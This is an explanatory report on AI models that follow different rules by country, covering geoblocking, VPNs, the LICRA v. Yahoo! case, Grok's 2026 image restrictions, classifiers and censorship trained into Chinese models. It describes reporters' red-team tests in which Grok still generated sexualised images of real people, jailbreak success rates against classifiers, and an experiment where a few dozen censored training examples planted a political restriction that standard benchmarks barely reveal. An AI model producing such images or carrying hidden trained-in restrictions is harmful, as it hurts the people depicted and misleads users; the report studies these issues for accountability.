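# AI Models That Follow Different Rules in Different Countries: Borders, VPNs, Minorities and Diasporas

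## Why an AI model may behave differently in different countries

A geofenced model policy is a rule that changes how an AI model or service behaves depending on the user's country, or some other link between the user and a place. Under such a rule, a chatbot may refuse a request in one country and answer it in another, leave out a feature such as image generation, or be unavailable. The bluntest form is geoblocking, which means blocking users who appear to be in a given place from a service, feature or item. Websites have done this for about twenty-five years, and AI companies now use the same technique and face most of the same difficulties.

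A provider applies a geofenced policy within its own service, whereas a state enforces a national ban by having the country's internet companies block the service, with or without the provider's consent. Both happened to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block it, because of pornographic images (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In places where using AI to undress real people in pictures is illegal, the social network X kept Grok running but disabled that function, according to *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

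A chatbot answers in Spanish because the user wrote in Spanish, whether the user is in Madrid or Chicago. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists local languages and accents, local laws, and cultural norms as separate parts of what the company calls localisation. Only the laws and norms require rules that vary by place.

A request to a chatbot travels from the user's device through an access provider, usually a telephone or cable company, to the AI company's servers. The servers check the account, put the system prompt (instructions from the AI company or a developer) before the user's words, and send everything to the machines that run the model. The answer returns the same way, often through a classifier, a separate model that checks text against a policy and can block it. Each packet of data carries two IP addresses, which identify the sender's connection and the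 recipient's. Internet registries assign these addresses in blocks to access providers, so a server can look up which company holds an address and usually guess the country. A VPN (virtual private network) relays the user's traffic through another computer, and the AI company sees that computer's address instead, so a user in Paris who connects through New York appears to be in New York. The model receives only what the servers pass on, so nothing in the request shows that this user is in France unless the user mentions it or some part of the service has worked it out.

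### Four reasons for a local rule

The first reason is local law. On 31 August 2026 the European Union put ChatGPT on its list of very large online services, making it the first AI chatbot on the list. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI then had four months to comply with duties to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content. Those duties protect users in the EU, and OpenAI may meet them by changing ChatGPT for everyone or only for those users.

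A provider's home country can also use export and security rules to restrict who may use the product abroad. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company switched both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Providers sometimes hold back a product in a country without being compelled to, because they are short of computing power, support the local language badly, or think the product is unready or unsafe for that market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% did so in the UK. The report attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases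 across both markets mainly to regulation, above all data-protection law, and nine to the companies' own reasons. These attributions rest on public sources, and the report calls them tentative. Companies also have some interest in blaming regulators for products that would have been late anyway. A delay may affect only one way of using a model. For example, the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the United States, but developers in the EU could build on the same model from the first day.

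The fourth reason is adaptation to local culture, which is the hardest of the four to separate from law. In February 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* described plans for a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, made with G42, an Emirati technology company. OpenAI would also keep offering the global version there, adjust it only where Emirati law prohibits content, and tell users when a restriction applied. The reason for a refusal matters to anyone who wants it lifted, because a company can quickly change its own preferences but can't repeal a law.

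### LICRA v. Yahoo!

The best-known early dispute over a rule of this kind began in Paris in 2000 and concerned auctions on Yahoo!'s American site. Yahoo!, a Californian company, ran yahoo.com in English from American servers, while its subsidiaries ran sites for some twenty other countries in the local language and under local law. Anyone in France could reach the American site by typing its address or clicking a link on Yahoo! France's home page. Article R645-1 of the French Criminal Code forbids the public display of Nazi emblems, and the French court found that users of the American site were auctioning about 1,000 Nazi and Third Reich objects, according to the Northern District of California's *Yahoo!, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2001).

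Two French associations, the anti-racist league LICRA and the students' union UEJF, sued Yahoo! in April 2000. LICRA had sent Yahoo! a letter giving it eight days to stop the Nazi auctions, but went to court after five. On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo! to take what the English translation calls "all necessary measures" to make it impossible to reach the auctions, or any page that defended Nazism or disputed its crimes, from France. The associations' lawyer later told American judges that the French words meant all reasonable or available measures, a standard that an imperfect filter could meet much more easily.

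Yahoo! replied that a French court had no authority over a service for Americans, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, would prevent enforcement in the United States. It also argued that nobody could tell which visitors were French. Gomez appointed three experts to examine this last claim: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's early architects.

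The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), dated 20 November, explains how the experts estimated the share of French users whom Yahoo! could identify by IP address. The association of French access providers told them that 20.57% of connections went through providers whose addresses did not look French. Its members served 87% of the people who went online from home. If everybody else is counted as untraceable, 79.43% of 87% gives about 69%, and the experts put the share at 70%. Many of the remaining users were not trying to hide. AOL's French customers appeared to be in Virginia, where the network AOL used had its headquarters, and employees of large firms appeared to be wherever the company's private network connected to the internet. Others hid on purpose behind "anonymizer" sites, which replaced the user's address with their own, as a VPN does now.

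Laurie and Wallon proposed asking users with these ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality on their honour. A cookie, a small file on the user's computer, would save Yahoo! from asking again. They thought that tracing addresses and asking for nationality would together catch close to 90%. This estimate assumes that about two in three of the untraceable users would tell the truth, and the order includes no measurement to support that assumption. Cerf objected that users could lie, that many refuse or delete cookies, and that Yahoo! would have to question people all over the world because of one French order.

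The 70% estimate deserves more trust than the 90% estimate. Gomez recorded that Cerf had accepted the 70% figure at the hearing, whereas only two of the three experts supported the 90% figure, which applied only to the auctions. The Ninth Circuit later pointed out in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006) that the panel gave no estimate above 70% for pages that denied the Holocaust. The panel observed that a foreigner who dialled a French access provider would receive a French address, but no one estimated how often foreigners would be misidentified as French.

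Gomez thought this was good enough. Yahoo! already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so it could hardly call the technology worthless without admitting that it had misled its advertisers. He suggested that Yahoo! also check the language of the user's browser and stop deliveries to French addresses. The second idea looks doubtful, because buyers and sellers on the site arranged payment and shipping between themselves. He also noted that Yahoo! already refused to auction human organs, drugs and live animals, and could add Nazi symbols to the list at very little cost. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,300 at the time) for each day of delay.

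Yahoo!'s next step was closer to that last suggestion than to the filter. In early 2001 it changed yahoo.com's auction rules for all users, banning items that promoted or glorified groups known for hatred or violence. It still allowed official stamps and coins, and it was less strict about books and films. Yahoo! always maintained that the new rules had nothing to do with the French orders. This angered an association of Auschwitz deportees, which tried and failed to have the company's former head, Timothy Koogle, held personally liable in France, according to The Lawyer's 2003 article *Yahoo acquitted over Nazi content as case moves to US*.

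Whatever the motive, the result was too strict for Americans and too loose for French users. Americans lost auctions that American law allowed, which is over-blocking, or applying a rule to people it was not meant to cover. French users could still find a copy of *Mein Kampf* at auction and reach Holocaust-denial pages through Yahoo!'s search engine. Each of these users was an escape, meaning a user whom the rule is meant to cover but does not catch.

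In December 2000, Yahoo! sued the two associations in California instead of pursuing its appeals in France. It asked for a declaration that the French orders on Nazi memorabilia had no force in the United States, and Judge Jeremy Fogel granted it in November 2001. He accepted that France may regulate speech in France. *Court shields Yahoo from French laws* quotes the passage where he wrote that an American court may not enforce a foreign order that chills protected speech within American borders. He noted that Americans online routinely break China's laws on religious expression, and asked what principle a court should follow if China sought to enforce an order of its own.

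His ruling was overturned, though no higher court said it was wrong about speech. In August 2004 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed it on the ground that Californian courts had no power over the French associations. Eleven judges of the same court reheard the case and dismissed it in January 2006 by six votes to five. Three of the six thought the court lacked power over the associations. The other three thought it had that power but that the dispute was not ripe, meaning too early and too uncertain to decide. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in May 2006, according to *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, a summary by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

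Judge William Fletcher, writing for the three judges who found the case unripe, read the French orders as applying only to users in France. If Yahoo! could obey without affecting Americans, then it was claiming a constitutional right to give French users what French law forbids them, and he was unsure whether such a right exists. He was not worried about the fine, because American courts do not collect other countries' penalties. He connected this rule with comity, the restraint that one country's courts show towards another's laws and courts. The five dissenters replied that the orders drew no clear line between allowed and forbidden material, and that such vagueness makes a company censor itself at home.

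Much of that disagreement depends on whether a filter can block content in France without affecting Americans. Gomez had ordered a follow-up report on compliance at Yahoo!'s expense, but the American judges found nothing in their record showing that it had been written, so the 70% figure remained an estimate. Susan Crawford, a law professor quoted at the time by the European digital-rights group EDRi, said the facts had let the court avoid the difficult diplomatic issues.

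The case also left it unclear whom the rule covered. The experts took the order to apply to French nationals as well as anyone connecting from French territory, and Gomez treated a user's declared nationality as a statement of location. An American tourist who answered honestly from a Paris hotel with a foreign-looking IP address would have passed the test, while a French student who answered honestly from Boston would have failed it. Neither they nor the ordinary French users of Yahoo! were parties to the suit, and the company's French site had to warn those ordinary users that they could be prosecuted for viewing the material.

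Local rules are harder to apply to an AI model than to an auction site, because a company can find and hide a listing, but a model writes each answer afresh. Which part of an AI service applies a local rule, how does the provider decide where a user is, and what happens to travellers and people who use a VPN? What can courts demand when a filter lets banned content through or two states give opposite orders, and how do these rules harm minorities at home and emigrants abroad?

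## Where in an AI service a local rule is applied

A provider can apply a local rule at six points inside its own service. If it lets people download a model, it can also apply the rule through the licence. The table lists these points in the order a request reaches them. The early checks are easy to run and crude, because they depend only on who the user is or where the user seems to be. Classifiers and search filters examine the material itself, so they can leave most lawful requests alone, but they have to identify what each text or page contains.

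| Point | What the provider checks | What the user gets | Usual failure | Cost | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service | Apparent location | An error page or notice | Lawful uses disappear too | Cheap to run, but loses every customer there | Yes |
| One feature | Apparent location and the function requested | The service without that function | The function stays open by another route | A separate check on each route | Only if the user knows the feature exists elsewhere |
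| Account | Country, age, payment or ownership | No account, or a reduced one | Old records, borrowed accounts | Identity checks, lost sign-ups | Usually |
| System prompt | Country, before the conversation starts | An answer shaped by hidden instructions | The model ignores or over-applies them | Almost nothing | Rarely |
| Classifier | The request and the answer, against a local threshold | A refusal or a cut-off answer | Misses and false alarms | Extra computing on every message | The refusal, but often not the reason |
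| Search filter | The pages a search tool returns | An answer written without those pages | Other sites carry the same material | Upkeep of lists | Rarely |
| Licence | Where the downloader lives or has its business | No legal permission to use the model | Copies circulate | Drafting, then lawsuits | Yes, for those who read it |

### Closing a service or a feature

In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. The dispute was about personal data, but the block applied to every use of ChatGPT, including requests for recipes.

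A US state's law can also lead a company to withdraw an AI service from that state. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and the start-up Slingshot AI withdrew its therapy app, Ash, from the state. The Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who tried to download Ash got a message urging them to email their legislators and arguing that the law had shut out apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to do harm. Slingshot had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the law did leave such a gap, since someone in Chicago could still talk about depression with ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as therapy.

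Withholding one feature costs a provider much less, and companies have done it in Illinois and Texas for years. Illinois's biometric privacy law of 2008 requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In Texas the attorney general enforces a similar law, with penalties of up to $25,000. Google left both states out in 2018 when its Arts & Culture app began matching selfies to paintings. In 2022 Meta switched off face-tracking filters in both states, saying it wanted to avoid lawsuits, though it insisted that the filters did not recognise faces and that neither law covered them. In December 2025 Amazon's Ring withheld its doorbell face-recognition feature from both states and from Portland, Oregon. A company may therefore withhold a feature because it fears what a court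 might decide, even if the law does not forbid the feature.

### Grok in January 2026

The restrictions on Grok had a different problem, because users could reach the same function by several routes. From late 2025, people on X could have Grok alter a picture of a real person by typing a short request, and many used it to undress women and children in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. X initially responded by limiting image editing to paying subscribers. TechSpot reported that this stopped only free users who asked Grok in a public reply. Anyone could still edit pictures on the desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in the app.

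On 14 January X announced two more measures in a statement quoted by Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This block applied to all users, and X did not mention any country. Separately, X said it would geoblock the generation of new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Kurtenbach merged the two measures and described the editing block as local. According to TechSpot, the UK was one of the places where the geoblock applied. In a statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), Musk had described Grok's operating principle as obeying the laws of "any given country or state".

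Neither measure worked reliably at first. Taylor Wessing cites reports that on the morning of 15 January users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate swimwear pictures of real people, because the changes covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant inside X. The same day Kurtenbach's news agency, the Associated Press, found that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's own website and app. Matthews (2026) pointed out that X's statement had not mentioned the website. Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics uploaded a photograph there and asked for the person in a bikini, and Grok produced the image. Eleven days later, according to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*, the tool still worked in the Grok app and for verified X users in the UK, the US and the EU.

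The most systematic test was Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts modelled on real abuse. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later it did so for 29 of 43. By then, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok's public account on X was producing fewer of these images and most of the trouble was in the private chatbot. Because the totals combine all the reporters' prompts, they can't show whether Grok treated countries differently. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. A refusal that applies everywhere has a practical advantage over a geoblock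 because the provider does not need to know where the user is.

The British government welcomed the announcement, but the communications regulator Ofcom continued the investigation it had opened on 12 January. The European Commission said it would assess whether the changes protected people in the EU, and opened a formal investigation on 26 January. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok inquiry in October. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed that new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

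Even a perfect geoblock would have left a gap, because X's rule depended on the user's location and the person harmed is the one in the photograph. Rachel Morrogh, who runs the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, said in the Law Society Gazette's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026) that users in countries without a ban could presumably still alter pictures of people in countries with one. An Irish woman's protection would then depend on the law in the user's country. Morrogh also said that VPNs made the block easy to avoid.

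### Accounts, hidden instructions and classifiers

Even if the service and the feature are both open, the provider can turn a user away because of the account. Providers usually record a country for each account, based on a phone number, payment method or app store. Some also check other details, such as ownership. Anthropic refuses companies that are majority-owned from countries it does not serve. X's limit on free users was also an account rule, but it did not depend on country. X said that paying subscribers could be held accountable, since a payment can be traced to a person. Account checks can fail because people move, share logins and buy accounts from others without the record changing.

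Once the account passes, the provider can change the system prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, instructions from developers, requests from users and finally weak defaults. OpenAI created the system level so that it could vary rules by product and by user characteristics such as age. Rules could vary by country in the same way. The provider's software would look up the user's location and add a sentence such as "the user is in Germany, where the law forbids the following", which neither developer nor user could override.

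An instruction in the system message is the easiest way to write a narrow rule and one of the hardest to notice. The *Model Spec* states that developers may not be aware that a system message exists, and that users typically see only the messages meant for them. The model also has to interpret the instruction, so it may refuse harmless questions on a nearby subject or forget the rule in a long conversation. Semafor points out that models are somewhat unpredictable, unlike the software that companies use to filter posts, and that users can talk a model out of its restrictions (jailbreaking).

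A classifier works outside the conversation, so a user who jailbreaks the model must still get past it. It scores how likely a request or an answer is to break a given rule. The provider blocks anything above a threshold, and can set the threshold lower in a stricter country. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in tests, classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

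Even a small rate of false alarms matters, because few requests break any given national rule. Suppose 100,000 requests arrive from one country and 100 of them are forbidden there. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block 95 forbidden requests and 999 lawful ones, so about nine in ten of its refusals will be mistakes. If the provider lowers the threshold to catch the remaining five forbidden requests, the classifier will block even more lawful ones.

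### One model that follows interchangeable policies

Anthropic generated training examples for its classifiers from a written list of rules, so adding a rule meant generating new examples and training the classifiers further. A provider with dozens of national rulebooks would find it much easier to give one model a different rulebook in each country.

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary, Magooda and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model to follow a policy in its system prompt. The policy states in ordinary language what is allowed, such as depictions of violence for a game studio. Ordinary models often fall back on the general caution they learned in training, so the researchers trained a model specifically to follow such policies. They generated many artificial policies from a list of risk types and collected several answers to each prompt. A second model then judged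 which risks each answer contained and whether it addressed the question. Answers containing a forbidden risk received the heaviest penalty, and answers that dodged the question received a lighter one. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

Their measure multiplies two numbers for each answer and averages the products:

score = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ × sᵢ)

N is the number of answers, h is helpfulness from 0 to 1, and s is +1 if the answer follows the policy and −1 if it does not. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and a helpful answer that breaks the policy lowers the average. The trained model scored clearly higher than the same model given only the written policy, even under policies not used in training, but it still gave some helpful answers that its policy forbade. The policies described products and workplaces, not national statutes, which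 are longer, vaguer and open to dispute in court.

OpenAI later moved the same idea into a separate classifier. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that read a policy and a piece of content together and return a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI tested them on several policies at once, counting a case as correct only if every verdict was right, and even the larger model succeeded in fewer than half the cases. OpenAI said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, and that its own internal version used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. A provider could therefore put a new national rule into force in an afternoon, but the model would make more mistakes and cost more per message than a purpose-built classifier.

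### Search results and licences

Many chatbots search the web before answering, so the provider can also filter the search results, removing pages before the model reads them. The user then gets an answer with no sign that anything is missing. The EU has banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik since 2022. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in 2025, about 18% of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state. A list of banned sites is easy to apply, but it misses copies of their articles on other sites and doesn't change what the model learned in training.

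None of these checks works on a model that runs on someone else's computer. A company that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can only attach conditions to them. Meta's September 2024 terms for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 withhold the licence from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation, and it kept the restriction for Llama 4 in 2025. The terms exempt end users of products built on the models, so a developer in Lyon may not build an app with Llama 4 but may use one that somebody in Boston built. People who ignore the terms can run any copy they find, and Meta has to discover them and decide whether to sue.

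### OpenAI's localisation policy

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI said that it may adapt language and tone to a particular country and leave out content where the law requires it, but may not change "the substance or balance of facts". In Estonia it is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. Some limits apply to every deployment, including a ban on using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or the exclusion of people from civic life.

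The most specific commitment covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. When a legal restriction affects an answer in these products, OpenAI promises to state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information, and to identify anything it has added.

These commitments conflict when a law requires one-sidedness. Semafor gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request breaks local law. An answer that leaves out one side of that subject changes the balance of facts, even if it carries a label. The 2025 *Model Spec* puts the law first, since it says localisation must not override the more important principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy has no test for when an omission required by law becomes the kind of exclusion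 that OpenAI says it will never allow.

OpenAI reorganised the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must exercise judgment where their instructions run out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red-line principles unchanged. They still include the exception for legal compliance and a promise of "further transparency" when OpenAI significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example because of local laws. That promise is much looser than the February policy's label on each answer. The principles don't include the labels, so OpenAI could abandon them without changing the red lines.

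The balance-of-facts rule has survived in a similar form. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI promised not to intentionally use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the new text the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Two other changes could make answers vary more by place. Constantin reports a new section on following social norms, and because the promise to label omissions covers only those made for legal reasons, a model that softened an answer to suit local custom would not have to say so. Mowshowitz notes that the description of root rules now puts more emphasis on violations of "applicable laws", which differ by country. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document,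 so a commitment in the text does not guarantee the behaviour.

The version for the United Arab Emirates is the hardest test of the policy. Semafor reported the same day on a ChatGPT fine-tuned, or given additional training, for use by the country's government. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might carry content restrictions. A single anonymous source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI may not have agreed to this. The chairman of G42, OpenAI's partner in the project, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

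OpenAI might not have to apply its balance-of-facts rule to a chatbot that follows a royal family's political line, although the two look incompatible. It promises to follow the rule in products it offers directly to consumers, but the 2025 *Model Spec* only encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' subscriptions to follow the same principles. A chatbot for civil servants could therefore fall outside the promise, as could the one for Estonian students, which is part of OpenAI's education service. OpenAI responds in the *Model Spec* that anyone can turn to its consumer products for a transparent version, which in the UAE would be the global ChatGPT, with legal omissions labelled.

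### What users learn about a restriction

A provider can omit content silently, refuse without giving a reason, or label the omission. Silent omission misleads users most, because an incomplete answer looks complete and gives them no reason to look elsewhere. A refusal without a reason at least shows that something is missing. In 2024 Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from answering many election questions, starting in countries with upcoming votes, such as India. Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search. Voters could not tell from this reply whether the cause was a law, a company decision or a technical weakness, so they did not know whom to complain to.

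Websites have had a standard label for legal blocks since 2016. Web servers send a numeric status code with every response, such as 404 for a page that does not exist, and the code 451 means that the page is unavailable for legal reasons. Under the standard, the response should also explain which law is involved, who made the demand and whom it covers. Because the code is a number, researchers can write a program that visits thousands of pages and counts the blocks. The code applies to a whole response, however, so a chatbot answer with one paragraph missing arrives with the ordinary code for success. OpenAI's labels could identify the missing part, but they are sentences in a conversation, so outsiders would have to ask many questions in many countries to count them.

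How reliably a service can notify users that a local rule changed an answer depends on where the provider applied the rule. A classifier that blocks an answer, or a filter that drops a search result, leaves a record that software can turn into a notice. If the rule is in the system prompt, the provider has to rely on the model to report what it left out. If training removed the material or made the model unwilling to discuss it, nothing happens during the conversation that could trigger a notice.

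## Restrictions trained into a model and what happens abroad

A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants. This training adjusts the model's weights until it also declines similar requests that were not among the examples. Nothing in the weights ties these refusals to a country, so the model treats the same question alike in Shanghai and São Paulo. A developer could train a model to refuse only when the system prompt names a particular country, but whoever runs the model writes that prompt and can change the country it names.

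A refusal trained into a model is part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the refusal but not the provider's other checks. OpenAI can keep an Emirati version of ChatGPT inside one service because it does not publish ChatGPT's weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Companies in other countries could then run R1 on their own machines, with its refusals included. Researchers have measured this effect best in Chinese models, because outside organisations have catalogued the topics that China censors and several Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

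### What Chinese law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the country's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (Library of Congress, 2023). This covers most popular chatbots. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025 and that providers need a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.

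Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The Measures therefore don't stop a Chinese firm from keeping an unrestricted model for its own engineers or offering one only to users abroad. A company that serves everyone with one model can comply in two ways, and Chinese companies have used both. It can train the restrictions into the model, in which case users abroad get the same refusals, or it can leave the model alone and put a filter on the service.

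### Filters on the service and refusals in the weights

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the filters on Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the data passing between its server and their browser. Software separate from the model stopped some questions on arrival, some after a web search, and some while the model was writing its answer. When the researchers asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen produced an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, which the page then replaced with a content warning. The filters on questions almost always gave the same result. The filters on answers were much less consistent, because a model words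 its answer differently each time. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked the same way on all five tries.

A provider could switch such a filter off for foreigners, and the messaging app WeChat does apply different rules to Chinese and international accounts. The five chatbots apparently did not switch theirs off. On public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao consistently blocked the same questions as soon as they were submitted. These tests did not include mainland China, where the filters may have been stricter.

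DeepSeek also filters its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that the API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Software around the model produces errors of this kind, so these errors help researchers tell a filter from a trained refusal.

Downloading the weights removes these filters. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined the censorship that remained in R1. The researchers gathered questions about China from Reddit, Twitter and a chatbot, threw out any that one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly. R1 refused fewer than 3% of these outright. For the rest, it skipped its reasoning and produced a stock statement in praise of China, for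 example that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part" of Chinese territory. Since the researchers kept only the prompts that R1 failed on, the total doesn't measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, they had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics.

The downloaded version of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but the same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website. A user abroad could therefore escape QwQ's restrictions by running the model on their own computer, but doing the same with R1 left its restrictions in place.

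Moving a model to a foreign host does not remove these restrictions either. Naseh and colleagues sent the prompts to DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, on Microsoft's cloud. About 13% drew a stock statement or a refusal. Nearly all were stock statements, which an American company's safety filter is unlikely to have produced.

Restrictions can also pass from one model to another through distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The six distilled models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 censored at most 0.3% of the prompts, though *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version sometimes stopped reasoning immediately and refused to answer. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about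 Taiwan and some questions on other Chinese topics, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed. If a developer in another country trains a model on a Chinese model's answers, a few dozen examples could be enough to pass on a restriction that the usual tests might not reveal.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to each model, in up to 100 separate conversations. When prompted in Chinese, the Chinese models refused at rates from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model exceeded 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers, 8% to 22% compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace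 Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The accuracy gap is weaker evidence of censorship than the refusal gap, because the ranges overlap and a model may invent facts about a person it knows little about.

In Pan and Xu's study, the gap between Chinese and other models mostly closed on the 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker or trained on different text. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming Chinese model, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. But it came from a university, and one model is not enough to show that the law made the difference. Pan and Xu used APIs, so their refusal rates may reflect both filters and trained behaviour. Models sometimes refused harmless questions too. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a slogan praising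 Mao is carved into rocks nearby.

A rule trained into a model can depend on which country a question is about, but not on where the user is. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests when the cities were Chinese, 24% when they were in a foreign democracy and 28.5% when they were invented. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but declined the same request for Chinese cities. A user in Toronto would therefore encounter China's restrictions much more often when asking about Shanghai than when asking about Toronto. The models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with stating an opinion, even when the activity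 supported the government.

### The same question in another language

The language of a question can change the answer because companies write filters for particular languages and models learn to refuse from examples in particular languages. The table shows the share of the 80 questions that each service blocked at least once in Ablove and colleagues' test.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
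|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The totals differ only modestly, but Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same set of questions on arrival in both forms of Chinese and a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in Chinese.

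The differences in R1's weights were larger. Naseh and colleagues had a model translate their 10,030 prompts, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They suggest that DeepSeek emphasized some languages less when it trained the restrictions. The English figure is 100% only because of how they chose the prompts, so some drop on a second test was likely in any language. But the Chinese figure hardly dropped, which suggests that language caused much of the difference.

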